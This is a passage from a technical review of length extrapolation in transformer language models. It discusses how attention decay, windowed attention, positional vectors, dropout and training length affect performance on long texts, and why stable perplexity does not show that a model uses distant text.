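Heads 10, 11 and 12 decay more slowly than 1/n, though head 10 is borderline: the appendix's estimate of 6.95/h would give it an exponent of 1.04, slightly faster than 1/n. The other nine heads decay faster than 1/n over these distances, some much faster. This could explain why Sandwich gets only slightly worse on long texts while the 1/n model collapses. ALiBi models also did much better with a mixture of steep and flat heads than with flat heads alone.

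#### How long dilution can take

An infinite total does have a consequence. With bounded content scores, Lian proves that a finite total is necessary for a bounded window as well as sufficient. Without it, any fixed number of recent tokens eventually loses nearly all of its attention. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) puts a number on this for the case where all scores, including the bias, lie between −λ and λ. If K tokens are near and M are far, the near ones hold a share of at most

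K e^(2λ) / (K e^(2λ) + M)

This tends to zero as M grows, but it can do so very slowly. For Sandwich's flattest head with equal content scores, 2λ is 16, and the formula guarantees that the latest 512 tokens hold less than half of the weight only after about 4.5 billion more tokens. Their share actually falls below half much sooner, and is already down to 53% at 8,192 tokens, but the proof alone doesn't predict trouble at any tested length.

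Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, observed the same kind of slow dilution in a small rotary model. They trained a single head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places back. On average, the learned scores formed a weighted sum of cosines of the distance, which is bounded like Sandwich's bias. When the target was three places back, their fitted curve for its attention weight falls from about 87% at 16 tokens to 69% at 48, and would reach 50% at about 105. When the target was one place back, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens, compared with 5% for guessing. Attention on the right token declines with length in such a model, but it can stay high enough to give the right answer at several times the training length.

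### Forcing exponents above or below 1

Lian tested the boundary more directly by training models that could learn their exponents only within set limits. The models had 25 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and used rotary positions, a logarithmic distance bias and a training length of 512. The last column of the table shows the average share of attention on tokens more than 512 positions back.

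| Exponents allowed | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 16,384 tokens | Attention beyond 512, at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 31.1 | 54.9 | 59% |
| Any positive value | 31.2 | 48.8 | 55% |
| Above 1 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 16% |
| At least 1.25 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 11% |
| At least 1.5 | 31.4 | 29.5 | 7% |
| ALiBi instead | 31.3 | 28.8 | 2% |

The models perform almost equally well at the training length, but those with exponents below 1 do far worse at 16,384 tokens. The harm appears only at longer lengths. In a related model with fixed exponents from 0.1 to 1, the average loss at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens was the same as at 512.

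Keeping exponents above 1 still doesn't explain why the models are stable. In the first three models limited to exponents above 1, about two fifths of the heads settled below 1.1, some as low as 1.0001. Lian shows that an exponent of 1 + δ behaves like an exponent of 1 up to lengths of about e^(1/δ), which is 22,000 tokens for an exponent of 1.1. These heads therefore spread their attention almost exactly as 1/n would at every length in the table, even though their totals are finite. The models are presumably stable because their other heads decay faster.

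The share of attention beyond the training length is more useful for predicting results at a given test length than whether the series converges. Lian estimated this share from the bias formula before training and used the estimate to choose the minimum exponent of 1.5. If every head has an exponent of exactly 1.5, the formula gives an increase of 1 percentage point in the share between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. The measured increase was 0.4 points. For a minimum of 1.25, the estimate was 4.3 points and the measured increase was 1.5 points. The estimates were too high partly because most heads learned exponents above the minimum. With the learned exponents, the formula gives 0.6 and 2.3 points.

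The models with a minimum of 1.5 also show that a finite window can be more than eleven times the training length without causing a collapse. Between 27% and 31% of their heads settled at or just above that minimum, where the single-layer field at ε = 1% is about 5,900 tokens.

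## What the training length has to cover

Sandwich and KERPLE extrapolate with receptive fields much longer than their training sequences, so short sequences can prepare a model for long texts without covering its whole field. What they must cover is less clear, and "coverage" could mean three different things.

"Receptive field" can mean the reach of the whole stack, which is all the text that influences a prediction through any number of layers. Chi and colleagues use the term this way, whether they calculate the field from the mask or measure it with gradients. In a model with 22 layers, a window of 512 tokens and a training length of 2,048, information can travel from more than 11,000 tokens back. If the training length has to cover that whole reach, the model is at risk on long texts whatever its positional scheme.

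Another possibility is that training only has to cover the distances between tokens that attend to each other within a single layer. No head in this model attends to a token more than 511 positions back, and every training sequence contains each of those distances many times. If only these distances matter, longer texts pose no risk to this model, while a model with full attention may fail once a text is longer than its training sequences. Unseen rotation angles are a special case of this idea.

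Finally, training may have to cover the internal states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. A layer can malfunction if the vectors it receives far into a text are unlike any it received in training, even if training covered all the distances. Knowing the architecture usually isn't enough to predict whether this will happen, so someone has to run the model and compare the vectors at position 5,000 with those at trained positions.

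### Six versions of TinyLlama

An experiment in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* helps separate the three. The researchers started from TinyLlama-1.1B, a small rotary model with 22 layers, and trained six versions that differed only in positional scheme and attention pattern. Each was trained on another 50 billion tokens, with a training length of 2,048. The table shows their behavior on texts of 8,192 tokens.

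| Positions | Attention | Reach of the stack | Longest distance in one layer | Past 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | Whole text | 8,191 | Fails |
| Rotary | Full | Whole text | 8,191 | Fails |
| ALiBi | Full | Whole text | 8,191 | Fails |
| None | Window of 512 | Whole text | 511 | Fails |
| None | Window of 80 | 1,739 tokens | 79 | Stable |
| Rotary | Window of 512 | Whole text | 511 | Stable |

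The window of 80 reaches 80 × 22 = 1,760 tokens by the rounded formula and 1,739 exactly. This fits inside the training length, so the strict coverage argument is enough to guarantee stability. ALiBi's failure agrees with tests of larger ALiBi models, which broke down at about 1.5 times their training length.

The two models with a window of 512 are more informative. They have the same theoretical reach, more than five times the training length, and they attend over the same distances. On a collection of books, the perplexity of the version without positional encoding rose from 12.86 at 2,048 tokens to 713.51 at 4,096, and was still about 660 at 8,192, while the rotary version stayed stable. Neither theoretical reach nor attention distance accounts for both results, since the first implies that the rotary version should fail and the second that the version without positional encoding should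 be stable.

The coverage hypothesis could still be correct if the rotary version's empirical field were shorter than 2,048 tokens. The researchers did not measure gradients, so this remains possible. But then something other than the window would have to explain why the field is short with rotary positions and long without them.

### Positional vectors

The researchers' own explanation is about internal states. They averaged the output h of layer l at position t over N texts, about 32,000 in all:

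p(l, t) = (1/N) Σ_s h_s(l, t)

Averaging the hidden states at a given layer and position over many texts largely cancels out the content of the individual texts, leaving the positional vector for that layer and position. Even a model without a positional scheme develops such vectors, because the first token can attend only to itself, the second only to itself and the first, and so on. After one layer, only about the first four tokens have distinctive positional vectors. Later tokens acquire theirs by attending to the early ones, and with windowed attention this signal advances by at most one window per layer.

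Tokens that the signal has not reached share a single positional vector. The output at each of these positions depends in the same way on only a fixed number of recent tokens, so the average output is the same at all of them if the sampled texts contain similar material throughout.

This explains why the two windows without positions behave differently. With w = 80, the signal from the start can't get past position 1,738 even in the top layer, so the last 310 positions of every training sequence have the shared vector. A longer text only adds more tokens with that vector. With w = 512, the signal has reached all but four of the 2,048 training positions by the fourth layer. From the fifth layer up, a long text contains both the shared vector and the vectors of positions past 2,048, neither of which occurs in training.

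Positional vectors past 2,048 tokens closely resembled trained ones in the two stable models and changed rapidly in the other four. The vectors therefore tracked stability in all six models, but this is only a correlation, since a model that fails for some other reason would probably produce strange vectors too.

Two fixes provide better evidence because they don't change the model's weights. In the full-attention model without positional encodings, the researchers took the positional vectors of the trained range after the fourth layer, stretched them over twice as many positions, and used them to replace the model's own. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.58, while perplexity at 2,048 tokens rose from 11.92 to 13.54. In the model with a 512-token attention window, they doubled the window and multiplied the attention scores by 1.1, which lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens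 from 713.51 to 14.10.

The second repair is hard to explain by stack reach, because doubling the window also doubles the theoretical reach, to about 22,500 tokens, and the collapse still disappears. It makes more sense if the problem is in the internal states. With a window twice as wide, the signal from the start takes about as many layers to reach position 4,096 as it previously took to reach position 2,048, so the vectors stay close to the trained range. The multiplied scores complicate this explanation, because in the full-attention model without positions, multiplying the scores by 1.2 was enough on its own to bring perplexity at 4,096 tokens down to 17.05. Sharper attention may therefore account for part of the improvement. Both repairs also become less effective as length increases. At 8,192 tokens, the best perplexity was 73.79 with the stretched vectors and 29.30 with the widened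 window.

Rotary positions probably stabilize the windowed model because it can get the order of nearby tokens from the rotation and relies less on the signal from the start of the text. One test with the full-attention models supports this. Deleting the attention values of the first four tokens raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000 in the model without positional encoding, but only from 6.06 to 11.98 in the model with rotary positions. Removing only what distinguishes those tokens' positional vectors from the average one raised perplexity above 1,000 in both models, so the rotary model still depends on the start of the text to some extent.

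### Positions in the first window experiments

If a positional scheme can make such a difference, it matters whether Chi and colleagues used one in their six windowed models. Their formula for windowed attention has no positional term, and they mention no scheme for these models, but they don't say that there was none.

The results rule out absolute positions, because the model with w = 40 would hardly have had the same perplexity at every length if it had used them. A relative scheme inside the window is still possible, but it would be odd to leave it out of both the formula and the text, so the models most likely had no explicit positions.

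In that case, the experiments show only that windowed attention without position encodings becomes unstable when the empirical receptive field outgrows the training length, which is also where the windowed TinyLlama fails. The limit may be much looser with a relative position scheme. The KERPLE model with a 512-token window is consistent with this, since it did not collapse on code. Repeating the six experiments with rotary positions would settle the question with little compute, since Chi and colleagues trained each model in about five hours on one GPU.

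### Attention at fixed distances

Capps (2026), in *Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention*, tested models in which each head attends only to a short window and to a few fixed distances beyond it, which are Fibonacci numbers up to 987. With a window that covers distances 0 to 12, a head attends to at most 23 positions, however long the text is. The models had 60 million parameters, 16 layers, rotary positions and a training length of 1,024.

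In some models, Capps also multiplied the Fibonacci distances by a factor that rose steadily from 0.5 in the bottom layer to 1.5 in the top. The table gives perplexity on educational web pages.

| Attention | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.37 | 49.15 | 100.36 |
| Fibonacci, factor rising with depth | 42.02 | 41.65 | 41.45 |
| Fibonacci, same factors in shuffled order | 42.09 | 42.53 | 43.25 |
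| Fibonacci, factor 1 in every layer | 44.08 | 43.74 | 43.56 |
| Powers of two | 44.78 | 44.98 | 49.86 |

The first three sparse models in the table have a theoretical reach of almost 15,800 tokens, over 15 times the training length, and none of them collapses. Capps attributes this to the rotation angles. Full attention uses distances between 1,024 and 4,095 that never occurred in training, while the sparse models use almost none of these. The powers-of-two model fits this account, because on longer texts it starts using the distances 1,024 and 2,048 and deteriorates by 11%.

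The account doesn't explain everything. When the factor rises to 1.5, the largest distance exceeds the training length in seven of the 16 layers and reaches about 1,480 in the top layer. Training never included these distances, yet the model's perplexity on long texts improves slightly. The model with shuffled factors has the same unseen distances in different layers, and its perplexity gets worse by 2.8%. A few unseen distances can evidently be harmless, and which layers they occur in seems to matter.

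The experiment also does not refute the empirical form of the coverage hypothesis. Capps counts the distances that the layers can use but does not measure gradients. If 99% of the influence came from roughly the latest 1,000 tokens, the hypothesis would predict the same stability.

The early token curse does not explain the flat results. If the test segments did not overlap, subtracting the contribution of shorter contexts gives the best sparse model a perplexity of 41.3 on predictions with more than 2,048 tokens of context, compared with 205 for the full-attention model. But at the training length, the best sparse model's perplexity is 26% higher than the full-attention model's. Running the full-attention model on only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long text would also keep its perplexity at about 33 or below, which is better than any of the sparse models at any length. Capps did not try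 this or methods that rescale the rotation angles, but acknowledges that rescaling could narrow the gap on long texts.

### A bound on the training length

None of these experiments gives a rule for how long training sequences have to be. Early work on this question by Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced limit transformers, idealized models that accept inputs of any length, and proved that some finite training length is enough for them, without showing how large it is. Later that year, Izzo, Nichani and Lee derived a rule for the required length in these models in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*.

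Position can affect a limit transformer in only two ways. Its absolute position vectors repeat every Δ tokens, and its relative bias is zero beyond a distance of τ. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Let f be the correct function and g the trained model. Suppose that both are limit transformers, and that their outputs differ by at most ε on every input of up to N tokens.
2. Take any longer text x. Construct a text z of at most N tokens on which f gives nearly the same output as on x, and so does g.
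3. Since f and g agree on z, they nearly agree on x.

The difficulty lies in constructing z. In the one-layer case, attention on long inputs becomes a plain average over the tokens with the highest score, so the output depends on the proportions of different tokens in that average. A short text can reproduce those proportions closely, provided it isn't too short. For a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and weights of overall size C, Izzo and colleagues show that a sufficient length grows no faster than the larger of

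2^(p/γ) and C² Δ⁷ V⁶ τ² / ε²

where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. Doubling τ, the range of the relative bias, therefore quadruples the second quantity, and so does halving the permitted error. For two layers, they prove a bound that also grows with τ, V and the required accuracy, and grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

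The numerical values of these bounds are too large to be useful for language models, because V⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10^28 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But the bounds are upper limits, and the training length a model needs could be far smaller. Izzo and colleagues leave open how practical positional schemes would change that length.

Their experiments are more useful here. In one task, the input is a string of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a one-layer transformer has to compute

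sin(ω · (c_0 − c_1) / (c_0 + c_1))

where c_0 and c_1 are the numbers of zeros and ones. As the test length grew, the error rose and then leveled off. Longer training sequences lowered the plateau, and larger values of ω, which make the function change faster, raised it.

Every 0 and 1 affects the answer, however far back it is, so a model that solves this task has a receptive field as long as its input. No training length can cover that field at all test lengths, but a long enough one makes the error small on much longer inputs. The training sequences have to cover the range of proportions at a fine enough resolution. This is close to the internal-state reading, in which a model can handle a long input if short inputs also produce the same intermediate results.

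### Bounded and growing offsets

Some tasks require attention over larger distances as the text gets longer. A head that attends to the previous token reaches back 1 token at every length, but a head that copies the first half of a sequence into the second half by position has to reach back 10 tokens in a sequence of 20 and 40 in a sequence of 80.

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, proved that a single head with relative positions can transfer a task to longer inputs if the task requires attending a fixed distance back, but not if that distance grows with the input. Their theorem applies to heads whose scores depend only on distance and are highest at a single distance c. Any token with at least c tokens before it then attends most strongly to the token c positions back. Such a head is correct at nearly all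 the new positions of a long input only if the task requires distance c at nearly all of them. When the required distance grows with the input, the share of correct positions tends to zero.

A model can still fail on longer inputs when it needs only distances it saw in training. With sinusoidal vectors, at least one setting of a head's parameters makes it attend to the previous token at every length, but fitting the head to short inputs does not find that setting. The fitted head attended to the previous token at only 45% of the new positions at a length of 60 and 34% at 128, although the distance of 1 occurs throughout training. Many settings work equally well on the training lengths, so those lengths do not determine which one the model learns.

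Han and colleagues checked their theory against results from small transformers trained on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested on sequences of 30 to 80. They combined five positional schemes with seven tasks. Before training any transformer, they calculated a score for each combination from the positional scheme and the task. The score perfectly separated the six combinations that transferred to longer inputs from the 29 that did not.

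The theorem does not cover heads that use the content of tokens, and most of what language models do relies on such heads. For example, a model can copy a passage by finding the previous occurrence of the current word and attending to the word after it. This does not require a fixed distance, and Han and colleagues found that a task of this type transfers to longer inputs even when their positional score is zero.

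### Longer training and weight decay

Stack reach and attention distances depend only on the architecture. If either one determines how well a model extrapolates, two models with the same architecture and training length should extrapolate equally well. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, found large differences between such models. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, using a training length of 2,048 and a positional scheme that combines ALiBi with NoPE. Some runs used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting.

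With weight decay, performance on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps, and the score on the RULER tasks was 55% higher. That score then dropped to almost half its peak by the end of training, at about 80,000 steps. These curves come from the best of three runs in each setting, so one unlucky run does not explain them.

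The direction of the effect is surprising, because weight decay is supposed to help models generalize and the bounds of Izzo and colleagues shrink when the weights do. The experiment doesn't contradict those bounds, since they are only upper limits, but it shows that small weights don't guarantee extrapolation.

Another standard technique, dropout, had the opposite effect. During training it sets a random share p of the numbers in a vector to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. Transformers usually apply dropout to the output of each attention or feed-forward block, before a normalization step that divides the vector by its typical size. Dropout increases that typical size, so the average signal after normalization is weaker in training than in use, by a factor of

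(1 + κp/(1 − p))^(−1/2)

κ is the mean square of the block's output divided by the mean square of the whole vector. For p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.91. Vasylenko and colleagues removed this mismatch by applying dropout after the normalization, and designed a corrected version that also keeps the signal's variance nearly the same. With this version, their transformer scored 34.8 on RULER at 4,000 tokens and 12.3 at 8,000, compared with 3.1 and 0.1 for the model with weight decay.

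They then tested a larger model, SmolLM3-3B, which mixes rotary layers with layers that have no positional encoding. They gave the rotary layers a window of 4,096 tokens, kept full attention in the other layers, and trained the model on another billion tokens at a training length of 4,096. The first two columns of results show how often the model found a fact hidden in filler text. All the dropout runs in the table used p = 0.3.

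| Further training | Hidden fact, 8,000 tokens | Hidden fact, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| With weight decay | 0% | 0% | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2% | 0% | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 100% | 100% | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| The same, variance corrected | 100% | 99.2% | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

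Dropout makes results several points worse at the training length, but it completely changes the results on longer texts. All five models in the table have the same layers, windows and theoretical reach. Their rotary layers use only distances that occurred in training, but this did not keep the first two from collapsing.

The empirical field, by contrast, can change during training. Perhaps longer training teaches a model to use more distant text until its field no longer fits inside the training length. That would explain the decline in the 400-million-parameter models, and we can't rule it out because Vasylenko and colleagues did not measure gradients. But it doesn't explain the SmolLM3 result. If a model can find a fact anywhere in 256,000 tokens, its answers depend on text up to 64 training lengths back. Its training sequences do not cover its field on that task, yet it extrapolates.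 Other models with the same architecture and training length fail, so coverage alone can't account for the difference.

Another version of SmolLM3 benefited from this distant text on more than simple retrieval. Vasylenko and colleagues trained it at a length of 8,192 with corrected dropout and with attention scores scaled with the length of the text. On tasks that the model has to learn from examples in its input, its score rose from 62.5 with 8,000 tokens of examples to 76.6 with 256,000.

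Internal states offer a better explanation, and results from recurrent models support it. Buitrago and Gu showed in 2025 that these models extrapolate worse the longer they train, and attributed this to memory states that never arise in short training sequences. Vasylenko and colleagues found that dropout after normalization also helps recurrent models. Mamba2, a recurrent model with 1.3 billion parameters, found the hidden fact in 16,000-token texts in every trial when trained with dropout, and in none when trained without it.

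Dropout may work because it disturbs the input to every layer during training, which teaches the layers to tolerate small errors in the vectors. It may instead keep the vectors on long texts closer to the trained range. Comparing positional vectors in models trained with and without dropout could distinguish the two explanations. A model can also become better at extrapolating without further training. Averaging the weights of ten saved checkpoints of SmolLM3, with the windows added, raised its success at 8,000 tokens from 0% to 41%.

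The amount of training may also affect the limits Chi and colleagues found. Their models processed about 5 tokens per parameter. In the 400-million-parameter runs with weight decay, extrapolation peaked at roughly 16 to 37 tokens per parameter and had largely disappeared by 100. A 12-layer model with a window of 100 was stable after 5 tokens per parameter, but it might not be after 50. Measuring its empirical field at regular intervals during a longer run would show whether the field passes 512 tokens when the model becomes unstable.

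## What stable perplexity does not show

A model can keep its perplexity flat on long texts and still be unable to answer a question about their first page. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict from the few sentences before them. A narrow window or a steep distance penalty keeps perplexity stable by excluding older text, which worsens only the few predictions that depend on it.

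### A fact 5,000 tokens back

Suppose a locker code, 48213, appears near the beginning of a 6,000-token report, and a question 5,000 tokens later asks for it. The answer takes five tokens, one per digit. Model A's predictions depend only on the latest 500 tokens, which don't include the code, so it can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, a loss of 2.30 per digit. Model B uses the whole text and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, a loss of 0.01. The two models do equally well on the other 5,995 tokens.

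The two models' average losses over the whole report differ by 5 × 2.29 / 6,000, or 0.0019. If model B has a perplexity of 12.00, model A has a perplexity of 12.02. Yet model B produces the full code about 95% of the time, while model A produces it once in 100,000 attempts.

A test of length extrapolation would miss even this small difference, because it compares a model only with itself at different lengths. Model A does not have the code at a test length of 500 tokens either, so its loss on the five digits is the same as at 6,000 and its perplexity is flat.

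### How many tokens need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, estimated how much individual tokens depend on distant text. They took the log probability a strong model gave each token with all the preceding text, and subtracted the log probability it gave with only a short stretch, such as the latest 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2, meaning that the longer context made them over seven times as probable. Most gained less than 0.5. The share of tokens that depend heavily on text beyond a training length of 512 tokens is probably smaller still, since 512 is much more than 64.

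Small gains are more common. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* doubled the context given to three long-context models, starting from 2,000 tokens. In almost all settings, over 40% of tokens became easier to predict. Random fluctuation alone could produce that percentage, but consistently more tokens improved than worsened. Distant text therefore seems to help many tokens slightly and a few tokens a lot, and the few large gains barely change an average over all tokens.

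### Perplexity as a predictor of long-text performance

Doubts about perplexity go back to early work on context extension. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity ranked models differently from retrieval tasks and was less sensitive to declines in how well models used their context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reported that Llama 2, with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models with much longer windows. The paper suggested that perplexity mainly reflects local prediction, which would also explain ALiBi's low perplexity on long inputs.

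Fang and colleagues measured the perplexity of nine models on government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. They then repeated the comparison using perplexity on only the key tokens, which a separate strong model had identified as depending on distant text. Because lower perplexity is better, a measure that predicts benchmark scores well has a correlation with them near −1.

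| Benchmark | Correlation with perplexity on all tokens | Correlation with perplexity on key tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench (mixed long-document tasks) | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval (finding a number in a long list) | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.27 | −0.84 |

Nine models are a small sample, and these came from different developers. The differences in their tokenizers and training data could by themselves obscure any relation between perplexity and scores. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) avoided these differences by training 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, varying only details of the architecture and the training length. After further training on sequences of 64,000 tokens, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 at 32,000 tokens on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks.

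Perplexity before the long-text training predicted these scores poorly. Across 11 kinds of text, it explained at most 39% of the variation, and at most 20% for academic papers and code. These measurements show only that predicting short texts well doesn't guarantee using long texts well. The loss at the end of the long-text training is more relevant here, and it explained only 6% of the variation.

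Perplexity is a better guide to long-context performance when researchers compare ways of extending a single model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes experiments in which Lu and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B with several methods, including position interpolation and YaRN. Perplexity on government reports correlated significantly with scores on LongBench, RULER and a hidden-fact test. The models in such a comparison differ mainly in how well they handle long inputs, so differences in perplexity are less likely to have other causes.

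Even within one model, a large drop in perplexity does not guarantee correct answers. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), position interpolation cut Llama 2 7B's perplexity on a long arithmetic task from over 100 to 4.39 at 8,192 tokens. The paper cautions against reading this as success at the arithmetic, since a model can lower its perplexity by giving fairly high probabilities to locally plausible tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but still makes a mistake.

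### Parity and other reasoning tasks

Chi and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own schemes with the example of parity, where a model has to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (1101 has three, so its parity is odd). They note that Sandwich, KERPLE and T5 all still give recent tokens much more weight, which suits human writing but not a task in which every bit counts equally.

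A model that must determine whether a string of 5,000 random bits has an odd number of ones, but can use only the latest 500, is right 50% of the time, because the other 4,500 bits contain an odd number of ones half the time. Even with a longer receptive field, distant bits can get very little weight. With equal content scores, a bit 5,000 positions back gets about a thousandth of the latest bit's weight in Sandwich's flattest head, and about three billionths in ALiBi's. A head that weights all 5,000 bits equally can represent the proportion of ones, but flipping one bit reverses the correct answer while changing that proportion by only 0.0002. Parity therefore requires both a receptive field as long as the input and a precise way to combine the bits in it.

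Other reasoning tasks can rank positional schemes very differently than perplexity does. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small transformers with five ways of handling position on tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, then tested them on longer problems. ALiBi, the scheme best known for stable perplexity, generalized poorly, as did rotary and absolute positions. Transformers with no positional scheme (NoPE) did best overall, although the perplexity of the NoPE version of TinyLlama rose sharply just past its training length. The test problems were far shorter than documents, so the results show more about how models learn procedures than about how they use distant text.

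### Retrieval tests

Passkey tests, in which a model must repeat a number hidden in filler text, measure the use of distant text more directly than perplexity does. Kannekanti and colleagues found that Mistral 7B succeeded only up to the edge of its 4,096-token window. *INTRA* (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to use windowed attention in all 32 layers and tested whether widening the window helped the model find hidden facts.

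| Window | Theoretical field | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 575 | 18,369 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 65,505 | 0.556 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 131,041 | 1.000 | 0.111 |

With a window of 4,096, the theoretical receptive field is four times as long as the longer text, yet the score is close to zero. All the scores are multiples of one ninth, so they may come from as few as nine test cases, but the drop from 1 to 0.111 is too large to be due to chance.

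Like perplexity, short benchmarks can hide the loss. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it and restricted it at test time to a window that includes the first four tokens of the text. The scores are percentages.

| Attention | Average of six short benchmarks | Grade-school mathematics | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.5 | 50.8 | 98.9 |
| Window of 64 | 71.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
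| Window of 512 | not reported | 49.2 | 24.5 |

With a window of 64, the model keeps 99% of its score on the short benchmarks, which are mostly multiple choice. It loses nearly all of its score on RULER, and also on mathematics problems, which require it to write out its working and refer back to it.

ALiBi models have no hard cutoff, but those that Schröder and colleagues tested also lost most of their retrieval accuracy beyond the training length.

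Rotary models fail at retrieval for a different reason, and their failure also shows up in perplexity. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 345-million-parameter rotary model on 8,000-token sequences. The model found a single hidden fact in every 8,000-token text but in no 16,000-token text. With YaRN, it found the fact in 99% of texts at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. On a harder task, tracing a value through a chain of variables, its accuracy with YaRN fell from 42% at 8,000 tokens to 1% at 128,000.

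### Streaming and cheap inference

Some applications need only recent text. A system that captions live speech, for example, has to keep working for hours but rarely needs a sentence from the first minute. For such uses, the important property is stable perplexity on an unlimited stream, and a model that does not use old text can be a good choice.

An experiment by Kannekanti and colleagues illustrates the benefit of the window. With the window switched off, Mistral 7B failed all 30 trials at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and produced repetitive text, even when the key was only about 1,650 tokens from the end. With the window on, the model lost access to older text but found all six keys that lay within reach at those lengths.

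Sliding-window attention also reduced the time and memory needed for long inputs. Mistral's key-value cache stopped growing at 512 MiB, and the model took about 82 milliseconds to generate a token whether the text was 4,000 or 64,000 tokens long. Qwen2.5 7B, which uses full attention, slowed from 56 to 185 milliseconds per token over the same range, and its cache took up 3.5 GiB at 64,000 tokens.

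Chi and colleagues make this case for ALiBi. If a model keeps only the keys and values of the latest 2,048 tokens, each new token takes 2,048 scores per head. Generating 100,000 tokens then takes about 205 million scores per head, compared with 5 billion for full attention. A model with absolute positions could also drop old text, but the remaining tokens would change position at every step, so it would have to recompute all 2,048 each time, which takes about 1,000 times as many scores. A suitable positional scheme therefore greatly reduces the computation that truncation requires, which partly answers the objection that one might as well truncate the text.

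### Attention sinks

Dropping old text can still break a model if that text includes its attention sinks, the first few tokens, which absorb a head's spare attention. Softmax weights must sum to one, so when the window slides past the sinks, the spare weight shifts to ordinary tokens and adds irrelevant content to the head's output. The simplest remedy for a model trained with full attention is to keep the first four tokens visible, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did.

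Several newer models have a learned sink instead, a number z for each head that appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

a(m, n) = exp s(m, n) / (exp z + Σ_i exp s(m, i))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. For example, if a window holds 128 tokens with scores of 0 and z is 7, the real tokens together get about 10% of the weight, and the head adds very little to the token's vector. No particular token has to remain in the window.

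Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tested the learned sink in a 32-billion-parameter model that mixes full-attention layers with layers that have a 128-token window. The model scored 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without the sink and 58.3 with it. A model with full attention in every layer scored 57.3. Xiaomi reports no long-text results without the sink, so this comparison doesn't show how much sinks help with distant text.

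Bertsch and colleagues found that, on long texts, models with stronger attention sinks tended to have higher HELMET scores. Sink strength, measured as the share of attention on the first 100 visible tokens, explained 38% of the variation in scores across their models. The link may not be causal. Models that normalize their queries and keys had both weaker sinks and lower scores, so the normalization could have caused both.

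### Mixing windowed and full-attention layers

Many current models alternate two kinds of layer to combine local attention, which takes little compute, with access to the whole text. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2 mix full attention with windowed attention, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 mix full attention with linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

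MiMo-V2-Flash has 48 layers, of which 39 have a window of 128 tokens and nine have full attention. If a question refers to a fact 5,000 tokens back, a head in any of the nine full layers can attend to it directly, and the windowed layers that follow can use what it retrieved. The information doesn't have to be passed over short distances through dozens of layers. Only the nine full layers store keys and values for the entire text, which Xiaomi says reduces memory and attention computation nearly sixfold.

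The nine full layers also bring back the extrapolation problem. Even one full layer extends the theoretical receptive field to the whole text, and the distances between tokens that attend to each other grow with its length. For example, Vasylenko and colleagues tested a mixed version of SmolLM3 that failed beyond its training length until they trained it with dropout.

Developers mostly deal with this by training on long sequences. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then 256,000, and reports nearly 100% retrieval at lengths from 32,000 to 256,000. Since none of these lengths exceeds the training length, the result is evidence that the model uses its context well, but not that it extrapolates.

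Another mixed model's training shows that the difficulty lies in the full layers. InfiX AI's *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with three windowed layers for every full layer and a window of 512 tokens. When InfiX AI extended the model's training length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, it raised the rotary base of the full layers from 50,000 to 10 million and left the windowed layers unchanged. A 512-token window never produces unfamiliar rotation angles, however long the text is.

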